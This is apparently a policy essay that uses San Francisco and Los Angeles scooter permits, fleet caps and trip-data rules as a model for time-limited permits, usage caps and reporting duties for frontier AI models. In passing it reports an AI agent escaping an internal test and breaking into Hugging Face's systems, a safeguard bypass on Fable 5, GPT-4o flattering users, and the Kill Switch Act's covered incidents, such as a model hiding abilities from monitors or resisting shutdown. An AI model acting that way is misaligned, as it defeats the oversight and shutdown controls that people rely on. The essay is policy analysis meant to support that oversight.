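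However, an AI regulator could learn faster than a city. San Francisco's scooters provided 1.7 million rides in 2022. In July 2025, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day, or about 1.7 million a minute. Common problems would show up within weeks. Rare problems, such as a model helping one user in a hundred million to plan an attack, might take longer, and slow ones, such as people losing skills they no longer practice, could take years. A short first term would be long enough to find the common problems, but the regulator would have to keep collecting data after renewal to find the others.

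Six months seems a reasonable first term, with the review starting after three months. A regulator that started later would probably decide to extend the permit before the evaluation, as San Francisco did in 2023. GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest model for less than six months, so the regulator also has to decide whether the permit should cover a model, a developer or a type of use.

### A model, a developer or a use

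A permit for each model fits the risk most closely, because a new model can have dangerous abilities that the last one lacked. But this requires a way to tell when a model is new. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The updated model flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew the change within days. If only new names required a permit, developers would have a reason to call new models updates.

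A permit for the developer avoids that problem and could last longer. It would suit matters that carry over from one model to the next, such as how well the company protects its weights from theft and whether it reports incidents honestly. On its own, though, it would let a company release a much more capable model under an approval it earned with a weaker one.

Permits for types of use work when the developer knows who its customers are and what they want the model for. Anthropic was in roughly that position when it limited Mythos 5 to selected customers. Such permits work badly for a public chatbot, where people ask for help with homework and with hacking through the same text box.

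The best arrangement is probably a two-year permit for the developer and a separate six-month approval for each frontier model, with any limits on use written into that approval. Similarly, the US government certifies an airline separately from the design of the aircraft it flies. San Francisco's permit does something like this on a small scale. SFMTA allows Lime 3,250 devices in total, but no more than 500 may be its seated LimeGlider model. Lime also needs the agency's approval to change the plans in its application.

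Some changes should trigger a new review before an approval runs out:

- a new model, or an update that scores markedly higher on the regulator's tests of dangerous abilities
- a new form of deployment, above all a release of the weights
- new powers for the model, such as controlling a computer without a person approving each step
- the removal or weakening of a safeguard that the approval relied on
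- a serious incident
- a change in who controls the developer, as when Bird bought Scoot

Routine updates should not each need a review. Since 2022, US law has let medical device manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance and then make those changes without a new application. An AI developer could do the same for updates whose test results stay within agreed limits.

An AI regulator would have no reason to copy San Francisco's ranking of applicants. Sidewalk space is limited, so the city had to turn away some companies that met its standards, such as Lyft, but approving one AI model does not leave less room for another. The regulator could keep the minimum scores and approve every model that met them. It should not limit the number of developers to suit the size of its staff, because that would protect the companies already in the market.

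A statute would also need to specify what happens if a permit expires before the regulator has finished its review. If the permit lapsed, businesses that depended on the model would lose it because of an official delay. If it renewed automatically, the developer would gain from slowing the review. The statute could allow a single extension of perhaps three months, at the existing usage cap, and require the regulator to publish its reasons. San Francisco's board published its reasons in 2026, but it authorized "one or more" extensions.

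## Caps on scooter fleets and on AI use

An end date does little to limit harm while a trial is running. Cities limited that harm by capping the number of scooters each company could put on the street. Some chose a fixed number, while others used a dynamic cap, which rises or falls by a published rule, usually based on how much people ride the scooters and how well the company follows its permit.

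### How cities calculate a cap

Cities usually measure use by the average number of trips a scooter makes in a day:

trips per vehicle per day = trips ÷ (vehicles available × days)

A low result means that scooters are taking up sidewalk space while hardly anyone rides them, and a high one suggests that people would use more scooters if the city allowed them.

SFMTA's *Powered Scooter Share Program Safety and Enforcement Update* (2022) lists 2,633,556 trips and 1,424,823 "devices" in San Francisco from July 2021 through October 2022, or about 1.85 trips per device. That is a daily average only if "devices" means device-days, so that one scooter on the street for 30 days counts as 30. The agency does not define the word, but it cannot mean separate scooters, because the three permitted companies could have only 5,500 among them in late 2022. If it means device-days, there were about 2,920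 scooters on an average day over the 488 days, which is plausible. Fehr & Peers found a similar average of 1.7 rides per scooter per day for 2022.

A dynamic cap adjusts the number of scooters a company may operate according to how often they are used. Santa Monica used one in the pilot that followed its dispute with Bird, starting Bird and Lime at 750 scooters each and Lyft and Jump at 250 each. A city with such a cap might review fleets every 30 days, allowing a company to add 10 percent if its scooters average more than three trips a day and requiring it to remove 10 percent if they average fewer than two.

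- A company with 1,000 scooters provides 100,000 trips in the first period. The average is 3.3, so its cap rises to 1,100.
- In the next period it provides 96,000 trips with 1,100 scooters. The average is 2.9, and the cap stays where it is.
- Winter comes and trips fall to 60,000. The average is 1.8, so the cap drops to 990.

The winter cut shows a weakness in the rule. San Francisco had almost 200,000 scooter rides in August 2022 and just over 60,000 in December, according to Fehr & Peers. A city that reviews fleets monthly would punish companies for the weather unless it compared each month with the same month a year earlier.

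A rule based only on trips also rewards companies for abandoning quiet neighborhoods, since moving a scooter downtown raises the average trips per scooter. To counter this, Los Angeles's 2019 permits allowed each company 3,000 vehicles anywhere in the city, 2,500 more in disadvantaged communities, and another 5,000 in disadvantaged communities in the San Fernando Valley, for a maximum of 10,500. The city also charged $39 a year for a vehicle in a disadvantaged community and $130 for one elsewhere.

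### What the caps did

The evidence that caps reduced crowding is suggestive at best. Complaints fell sharply in San Francisco's first pilot, which began with about half as many scooters as the city had at its peak before permits. But the same permits made companies deal with bad parking and gave the city a way to remove them, so the cap may explain only part of the drop.

A citywide cap also does nothing to spread scooters out, because a company could stay far below its cap and still fill a few busy blocks. In 2022, 79 percent of San Francisco's scooter trips began in five groups of neighborhoods, led by South of Market and the Financial District.

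By then the cap was not limiting total ridership. The companies averaged about 2,920 scooters on the street, well below the 5,500 that their permits allowed by late 2022. Lime may still have reached its own limit in the busy summer months. San Francisco later raised the cap for each of the two remaining companies to 2,750 and then to 3,250, although demand was weak.

The city's 2022 figures also suggest what a dynamic cap might have changed:

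| Company | Cap, late 2022 | Trips, July 2021 to October 2022 | Citations per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (Scoot) | 1,500 | 384,871 | 11.7 |
| Lime | 2,000 | 1,457,470 | 4.0 |
| Spin | 2,000 | 791,215 | 5.3 |

Lime provided 55 percent of the trips but had 36 percent of the total allowance. Bird provided 15 percent of the trips, had 27 percent of the allowance and received the most citations per trip. A rule that counted both ridership and compliance would probably have moved scooters from Bird to Lime. It would also have strengthened the largest company in a market that was already losing competitors.

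Companies found ways around the rules for poorer areas. Officials in one city told Fehr & Peers that companies had parked scooters at the edge of a priority neighborhood, where they could serve the wealthier area next door. San Francisco's rule is harder to evade because it measures how much of a neighborhood lies within a quarter mile of a scooter.

Some companies exceeded their caps. In 2024, Auckland and Wellington in New Zealand ended Beam's permission to rent out scooters after learning that it had put out more than it was allowed. Beam had left the extra scooters out of the data it gave officials. A city can send someone to count scooters on the street, but an AI regulator could not count users that way.

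### What an AI cap could count

Scooters get in the way roughly in proportion to their number, so it makes sense for a cap to count them. Harm from AI depends less closely on the amount of use. A million people asking for recipes may do no damage, while one skilled person with the same model could break into a hospital's network. A usage cap for AI therefore has to be designed around the harm it is meant to limit.

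A cap on the **number of users** is the closest match to a fleet cap. It suits harms that are small for each person but widespread, such as bad medical advice or flattery that encourages delusions. If a new model has such a fault, a cap of one million users gives the developer a chance to find it before it reaches hundreds of millions. The cap offers little protection against a capable attacker, who needs to be only one of the million users.

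A cap on users is also easy to evade, because one person can open many accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how Chinese AI companies bought access through resellers, who spread requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, according to The Hacker News (2026), and replaced those that Anthropic banned. A cap on users would have little effect without identity checks.

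A regulator could cap the volume of use by limiting how many requests a model answers or how much text it produces. This would slow harms that depend on bulk, such as spam, automated fraud and searching thousands of programs for security flaws. It would also slow distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's resellers were selling access for that purpose.

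A limit on each account fails in the same way as a cap on users, since a customer with 20,000 accounts gets 20,000 allowances. A limit on the model's total output is much harder to evade, because the developer can add up everything its computers produce. But fraudulent accounts would then use up capacity that honest customers need, and no limit on volume can recall answers that someone has already copied. During its distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

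**Computing power.** The regulator could instead cap the chips or chip-hours that a developer uses to run a model. This is the only cap on the list that would easily cover the developer's own use, such as thousands of copies of a model doing research inside the company. The regulator also wouldn't need to identify customers. But the cap would loosen as engineers got more work from each chip, so the regulator would have to keep revising it. The developer could also rent computers through another company and leave those out of its count, much as Beam did with its scooters.

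**Vetted customers.** When a few people could do great harm, who uses the model matters more than how many do. The developer or the regulator can admit only organizations that prove who they are and have a good reason for access. People can still get in by lying about their work, stealing a customer's login or finding a customer willing to pass on the model's output. Vetting also excludes many honest users, including small organizations that cannot handle the paperwork.

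A developer can offer a model to everyone but block **particular abilities**, such as writing working attacks on software. This has little effect on ordinary users, and it may be the best choice when the dangerous ability is a small part of what a model can do. But it is only as strong as the blocks. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the government imposed June's export controls on Anthropic after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. A patient user may also be able to split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces.

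Developers can tighten a limit on abilities by not letting customers talk to the model. In August, Anthropic began running its restricted Mythos 5 model inside a security product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because the customer cannot ask for an attack. That seems right, though a fix can reveal a flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new.

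Cities let a scooter fleet grow when people ride the scooters a lot, because heavy use shows that they are not just clutter. An AI cap could also be dynamic, but heavy use of a model shows that people want it, not that it is safe. Increases in the cap should instead depend on safety results, such as how often the safeguards fail in tests and how quickly the developer deals with incidents.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

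Anthropic has already tried a cap on customers. On April 7, 2026, it announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went instead to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

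The partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own systems, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word). At the output price, $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens, so Anthropic allowed heavy use of the model while strictly limiting who had access.

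The restriction failed on the day of the announcement, when a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They kept using it regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems (Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026)), which suggests that a developer has to vet its suppliers as well as its customers.

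Anthropic published its first results on May 22, halfway through the 90 days. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 rated high or critical.

Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them. About 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them.

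Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, they had fixed only 75 by the time of the update. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, which explains part of the gap, but some were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. This is a good argument for a cap, because if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while maintainers were still working through the backlog.

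Anthropic learned much less about misuse from the release. It had picked organizations with strong reasons to protect software, so their behavior is weak evidence of what the public would do with the model. Anthropic itself chose the participants, ran the trial and reported the results, whereas in San Francisco a public agency did all three for the scooter trial.

### From a short list to a standing program

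Anthropic set no end date for the restriction but widened access in stages. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, and required each to meet its security standards first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. One company's cap can therefore give defenders more time, but only until competitors release comparable models.

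The public waited nine weeks for Fable 5, the version with added safeguards, and Anthropic has kept Fable and Mythos separate since. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest Mythos, released in November, as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Vetted customers get the model with fewer blocks, so the cap on customers, which first applied to the whole model, now applies to a few of its abilities.

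Since October, security teams have had to apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Level | Main uses | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized test attacks, writing attack tools | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
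| Specialized | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants must prove their identity, which individuals do with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized level together with the US government. It normally keeps records of how participants use the models so it can look for misuse, but some customers are exempt.

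The program addresses several of the evasions. Participants may not use their access to serve customers without separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet approve any product that would let customers type their own requests to the model. This blocks the most obvious way to resell access. Anthropic also enforces the user limits automatically on its own developer platform. If an organization with a limit of 75 adds a 76th user, all its teams lose the special access until it removes someone. San Francisco, by contrast, had to monitor scooter fleet sizes and act after a breach.

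These terms show that a developer can run a usage cap, at least for a specialized group of customers. They also leave decisions about access to the developer. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that breaks its policies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to the strongest models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, and that AI companies now help decide who has it. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 showed that government involvement does not necessarily make the choice more open. A public authority could at least publish the criteria and hear appeals.

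### The AI Kill Switch Act

A regulator that can lower a usage cap needs developers to be able to comply quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act would require them to build that ability. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the required ability as being able to "throttle, suspend, or shut [models] down". Throttling a model means slowing it or reducing how much people can use it.

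The bill is weaker on throttling than that summary suggests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. DHS would only have to consider requiring milder measures, including throttling, disabling one ability, and moving customers to an earlier version of the model. These milder measures would be the most useful powers for a trial permit, because a regulator that can only shut a model down will hesitate to act on early signs of trouble.

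DHS could order a company to act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million
- the model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
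- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control

The company would have to report such an incident within 15 days of learning about it. If DHS issued an order, the company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could also go to a federal appeals court, but would have to obey while DHS reconsidered. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

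Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. Lieu's bill answers the first question by giving the power to DHS, which must consult the Commerce Department and the intelligence director. The objection is stronger on timing because, although the threshold of ten deaths is clear, the bill sets no minimum harm for a loss of control, and AI models pursue goals their developers did not intend in many trivial ways. The bill relies on DHS to keep its orders proportionate.

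The bill could also miss the models that most need watching. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, but only if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the bill would exempt a new model at launch, when a trial permit would be strictest, because the model would have no revenue from the previous year. DHS could change the definitions by rule.

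The bill might not cover even the incident that preceded it. In July, an AI agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A court might still decide that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agent reached another company's systems.

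In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. The bill would not cap any model's use before an incident, and it would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

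## What scooter companies must report to cities

A city with a fleet cap has to know how many scooters each company has on the street, and it usually gets the number from the companies. Most of them send it in the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a format that Los Angeles introduced in 2018. More than 1,200 cities and public agencies now use MDS, according to the *Technical Tutorial* (2026) from POLIS, a network of European cities that work together on transportation.

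### One trip, step by step

The Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) asked for more data than most cities did, and its *MDS API Technical Compliance Overview* (2020) sets a deadline for almost every message.

| What happens | What the company sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company prepares a new scooter | A registration for that scooter | Before it goes on the street |
| A worker puts the scooter on a sidewalk | A "drop-off" event with time and location | At that moment |
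| A rider unlocks it | A "trip start" event with a trip number | Within 5 seconds |
| The rider crosses the city limits | A "leave" or "enter" event | At the crossing |
| The rider locks it | A "trip end" event | Within 5 seconds |
| The trip is over | The route, with a point at least every 30 meters | Within 24 hours |
| A worker takes the scooter away | A "pick-up" event | At that moment |

A ride of 1.5 kilometers produces at least 50 points on a map. A full trip record also gives the vehicle type, distance, duration and price. Between trips, the city knows whether each scooter is available, reserved or out of service. Scooters in all three states count toward the company's cap while on public property.

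MDS has no field for the rider's name, contact details, payment details or account number, as the Open Mobility Foundation's *Privacy Guide for Cities* (2020) points out. Each ride gets its own trip number, so two rides by the same person look unrelated.

Los Angeles had companies send these messages to the city's computers as events happened. Most other cities left the records with the companies and queried what they needed.

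### Rules that a computer can read

Cities also send data to the companies. MDS has let a city publish its caps and restricted zones as code since October 2019, according to the Open Mobility Foundation's *Releases*. A no-parking zone becomes a short file with the outline of the area, a start date, an optional end date and a limit of zero parked scooters. The company's software reads the file, and its app can then prevent riders from ending a ride inside the outline.

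LADOT's *Mobility Data Specification Information Briefing* (2018) predicted that Los Angeles would soon be able to stop customers from ending a trip until they had parked in a proper place. *The Policy API*, by the software vendor Vianova, describes a more routine use, in which city staff add a no-parking zone on a web page and the companies' systems request the current rules and receive a map of them. According to POLIS, Bergen, Norway, at one point had more than 6,000 scooters and no rules for them, but now sends out parking areas and speed limits this way.

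Publishing a rule as code settles arguments about what the rule is. But the company still has to apply the rule, and locating the scooter to do so has been a problem.

### Who maintains the standard

LADOT transferred MDS to the Open Mobility Foundation in November 2019, according to the project description on ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software. Cities and other public agencies govern the nonprofit foundation, which also has companies as members. Its staff and members revise the standard in public meetings.

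Version 2.0, from May 2023, gave the push and pull systems identical fields. It also removed the route from the basic trip record (*Release 2023-12-18*, 2023), so a city can now ask for the start and end of each trip without automatically receiving the path between them.

The second revision, version 2.1, would add a dedicated feed for crashes, which MDS lacked for its first eight years. The foundation circulated a release candidate in April 2026 that also improves support for driverless taxis (Schnuerle, *OMF MDS 2.1 Release Candidate*, 2026). The MDS Working Group (2025) wanted the feed to also cover near misses, harsh braking, vandalism and scooters that tip over. The foundation's board had not approved the version by the end of April (Open Mobility Foundation, *Release 2.1.0*, 2026).

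### What cities did with the data

The foundation's privacy guide lists many possible uses for the data, from checking that a scooter has a permit to planning bus routes. The list is weak evidence that cities benefited much from the data, but some clearly did. San Francisco's consultants used trip records to show which neighborhoods riders started from. Staff in Austin, Texas, can track the location, use and maintenance of scooters in real time and check whether companies obey some of the rules.

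Austin also charges companies 15 cents a trip, which at 2.9 million trips in 2023 would come to about $435,000. It bills from the companies' monthly reports, which do not match the city's public dashboard. City staff attribute the difference to riders who book a scooter and cancel at the last minute. Companies include these bookings as rides in their reports, but the dashboard leaves them out, so a company may be paying for trips that nobody took.

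Location data was too imprecise to help much with parking, the problem that annoyed residents most. *Brief of Amici Curiae Seven Data Privacy and Urban Planning Experts* (Albert and Kortz, 2021) collected the evidence on GPS accuracy for a court. The brief supported Justin Sanchez, a rider who had sued Los Angeles over its data rules, but its figures come from government and academic sources. A GPS device is usually accurate to within 16 feet in ideal conditions and about 40 feet in ordinary ones. Among tall buildings, the error can reach a city block. A city therefore cannot use GPS to distinguish a scooter parked neatly at the curb from one lying across the sidewalk, because the two may be only four feet apart.

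### Austin's audit

Data on injuries was worse. In *Electric Scooter Enforcement Program* (2024), the Austin Office of the City Auditor examined whether the city enforced its scooter rules effectively and how those rules compared with other cities'. The auditors interviewed city staff and the companies, reviewed the companies' reports and surveyed eight other cities, including San Francisco, Seattle and Washington, DC.

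The nine cities had broadly similar rules. All capped fleets and limited the number of companies, and six used permits while three used contracts. The comparison covered only rules. The auditors tested data quality only in Austin, although staff in other cities said they also struggled to get complete collision data.

Austin requires each company to file a monthly report of the number, place, time and severity of collisions. Four companies operated in 2022 and 2023 and together provided about 6.6 million trips. Over the two years, one reported 342 collisions, another reported 21, and the other two reported none.

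The auditors thought it unlikely that the companies had reported every collision, and the trip counts support this. If the largest company, with 3.76 million trips, reported the 342 collisions, its rate was one per 11,000 trips. The rate would be higher if a smaller company had reported them. Even at one per 11,000, the smallest company, with 166,665 trips, should have had about 15 collisions.

The companies could have left collisions out of their reports without hiding anything, since they learn of most collisions only if a rider tells them, and Austin's rules never defined "collision" or "crash". The city's information was also flawed, because some of its "scooter" incidents involved privately owned scooters or Vespa-style motor scooters. Officials disagreed on the number of deaths as well. The scooter program's staff counted six since 2018, while road safety staff in the same department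 estimated two or three a year, or at least 14 in total.

Austin's transportation staff proposed standard collision reporting in February 2021, but the city still had not adopted it when the audit appeared three and a half years later. The department accepted the auditors' recommendations and promised definitions and consistent coding by March 2025.

A city that wants to know about injuries probably has to start with hospitals. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Safety of Micromobility* (2026) reports that linking police crash records with hospital data revealed underreported injuries.

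### Checking the data against the street

Machines collect location data, so no rider has to make a phone call. Cities still depend on the company to send all of it, which Beam did not do in New Zealand.

LADOT designed a two-part test. The first part is a desk check that each company has registered more than 250 scooters and recorded more than 100 complete trips. In the second, an inspector goes out and finds a scooter, compares its actual state with what the city's system and the company's app show, and scans its code. The inspector then rents it, rides for more than six minutes and at least 1,200 feet, and locks it. The city should have received notices of the unlocking and locking, and a day later the inspector checks for the route.

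Only the street test could catch a scooter that a company had left out, because the desk check uses the company's own submissions. LADOT's document describes the method but gives no results, including any error rate for scooter data. An inspector who tests a few scooters per company would miss a small hidden fleet unless the city chose the locations well.

### How a trip without a name leads to a person

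The best-known research on anonymous location data is *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues. They studied 15 months of phone records from about 1.5 million people, which located each person only by the hour and to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95 percent of the people, and two were enough for more than half.

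Blurring the data helped only a little. The researchers found that uniqueness falls roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser reduces uniqueness by about a fifth.

Albert and Kortz apply the result to scooters but skip the hard part, which is working out that two rides belong to the same person. They reason that each trip has two points, a start and an end, so two trips by the same rider make four points and would identify that rider 95 percent of the time. But the phone records tied all of a person's points together under one code, whereas MDS gives every ride a new number. Singling out a record also doesn't by itself put a name to it.

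Their simpler argument is more convincing. Anyone who sees a person riding a scooter, in the street or on doorbell camera footage, and notes the time, place, direction and brand can probably find that trip in the data, because two riders rarely match on all four. The record then shows where the rider came from and where they went. Journalists had already done this with New York taxis by matching time-stamped photographs of celebrities getting in and out of cabs to a supposedly anonymous list of trips the city had released.

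Trip data may identify a rider even without an observer if the start and end points are revealing enough. The privacy specialist Morgan Herlocker combined MDS data with public maps and picked out a midday trip from a high school to a block with a Planned Parenthood clinic. That alone does not identify the student, but a parent or classmate who knew who was absent might be able to work out who it was. A ride that starts outside a detached house narrows the search to one household. A GPS error of 40 feet makes the data useless for judging parking, but the right house is often still the most likely one.

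People outside the transportation department have wanted the records too. In Chicago, personal injury lawyers subpoenaed the city's scooter location database to solve a hit-and-run.

### Less intrusive options

Cities can learn a good deal without holding trip records, though each method gives something up.

Companies publish the location of every available scooter in a public feed so that apps can show them to customers. The feed uses a format called the General Bikeshare Feed Specification (GBFS). Anyone, including a city, can count scooters from it, but it omits those that are broken or in use, which also count toward a cap. Remix's *Mobility Data Specification (MDS)* explains that the feed also leaves out past trips and routes. The feed protects riders' privacy only if a scooter's code changes after each ride. Otherwise, a stranger could trace a trip by seeing where a scooter disappeared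 and reappeared.

A newer MDS feature reports which city-drawn zone a scooter is in rather than its exact location. That is enough to check compliance with a neighborhood quota or a no-riding area. Sanchez's complaint suggested collecting even less detail, only each scooter's neighborhood every two hours, to check how fairly companies spread their scooters.

The company can send **totals**, which are counts of trips by area and period. MDS replaces any count below 10 with −1, according to the Open Mobility Foundation's *MDS Data Redaction* (2021), because a total for one small area and a precise time could reveal where a particular trip ended. Zero also becomes −1, so a city can't tell whether a poor neighborhood had no rides or nine. Counting by the month or over a larger area usually solves this.

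Los Angeles let scooter companies wait a day before sending riders' routes. The delay prevents officials, or a stalker with access to the system, from following a rider in real time. It doesn't stop someone from searching the records a year later, so a city also needs to set a date for deleting them.

A separate firm can act as an intermediary, holding the trip records and giving the city only charts and alerts. Ride Report did this kind of work for more than 70 cities by 2021, and its *Cities of Oakland and Berkeley* publishes combined figures for those two cities, updated quarterly. Fewer officials see individual trips this way, but the records still exist, so the city's contract has to require the firm to protect them and not use them for anything else.

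### Which questions need trip records

Most of what cities wanted to know did not require them.

| Question | Data that answers it |
|---|---|
| Is a company over its cap? | A count of its scooters, with checks on the street |
| Do poorer areas get scooters? | Counts by neighborhood |
| How heavily do people use each scooter? | Total trips and scooters available each day |
| Where should the city build bike lanes? | Total rides on each street |
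| Do people ride through a closed area? | Notices that a scooter has entered the zone |
| Is a scooter blocking the sidewalk? | A photograph or an inspector |
| How many people get hurt? | Hospital and police records that identify rental scooters |
| What happened in one crash? | The record of that trip |
| Are the company's totals true? | A sample of individual records, compared with the street |

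Only the last two rows require data on individual trips. The Open Mobility Foundation's privacy guide makes a broader exception for enforcement, which it says generally needs recent, detailed data, while planning generally needs older, combined data. Albert and Kortz reply that the foundation's own zone feature is supposed to let cities monitor compliance fully without precise locations. They are right about what the feature can measure if the company reports honestly. But a company that would hide scooters from a detailed feed could hide them from a zone report just as easily, and the city would have less data to check the report against.

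A city could routinely collect only totals and have companies keep the trip records for, say, 90 days. After a company filed its totals, inspectors would choose a few hundred trips at random and compare them with rides they had taken themselves. Los Angeles instead collected the route of every ride in the city, most of which no inspector would ever look at.

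## What AI developers could be made to report

An AI regulator would have to choose, as Los Angeles did with scooters, between collecting totals and collecting individual records. Scooter records show where someone went, but AI records reveal much more, because a conversation with a chatbot may contain a diagnosis, a draft contract or the details of a divorce. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that an automated checker found information that could identify a person, a small group or an organization in about 10 percent of 5,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

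### Five kinds of data

| Data | What a regulator could learn | What it exposes | Do developers have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volumes of use | Whether a developer is within its cap, and how fast use is growing | Business secrets | Yes, for billing and planning |
| Categories of use | What people use the model for, and what changes after a launch | Sensitive facts, if a category is very small | Partly, from samples |
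| Misuse detected and accounts closed | Which abuses are common | Customers flagged by mistake, and hints for attackers | Yes, but each developer uses its own definitions |
| Incidents | What went wrong, and how quickly the developer responded | Security weaknesses and legal liability | Only those it notices |
| Raw conversations and agent logs | What happened in a particular case, and whether the other reports are true | Almost anything a user has typed or an agent has opened | For many customers, for a limited time |

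Usage volume is the easiest figure to require. Developers already measure it, since many business customers pay by the token, and a monthly total reveals nothing about any one user.

Sorting conversations by category can reveal harm that nobody would report as an incident. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this was more than a million people.

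Counts of misuse are harder to interpret. If a developer closes twice as many accounts as last quarter, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have become better at finding it. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's automated filters wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. The filters also flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, so they may have missed many that broke the rules.

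Raw logs are the most useful data for investigating a particular case and the most dangerous to hold. They are also incomplete, and the developer of an open-weight model has no logs from people who run it on their own machines.

### How Clio turns conversations into totals

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations, and now calls it Anthropic Insights. Claude itself does most of the work:

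1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details.
2. Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts them into groups.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
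4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Claude scores each description for privacy, and the system removes any that could identify someone.
6. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings.

For example, one user in WildChat, a public collection of chats, asked for a caption for a video on why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio put the request in a group about social media captions, under a broad heading for digital marketing. An analyst sees each group's name and number of conversations. Anthropic estimated that this analysis costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so a regulator could ask for one covering a sample of a million for about $500.

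Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, with topics they already knew. Clio matched 94 percent to the correct topic out of 20 broad ones, against 5 percent for random guessing. A regulator would care most about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, and on a second set of conversations about these, Clio got 84 percent right. The researchers think part of the drop came from Claude's reluctance to write about such subjects, which also made the test conversations worse.

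The privacy steps also worked well in Anthropic's own test. The share of items with identifying information fell from about 10 percent in the raw conversations to 1.5 percent in the summaries, and the checker found none in the final descriptions. But these steps also hide rare events, such as one person planning an attack, because the third step removes groups below a minimum size. When Anthropic uses Clio to catch misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorized staff trace results to accounts. Anthropic used Clio this way to find a network of accounts that were mass-producing keywords for search engines, though none of their conversations broke the rules on its own.

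Clio's privacy depends on several imperfect filters and has no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in a local copy of the system and recovered the medical history from up to 65 percent of the invented chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against the real system, partly because it doesn't announce which dates a study covers until afterwards. A permit would weaken that defense, because everyone would know that the developer had to report on every quarter.

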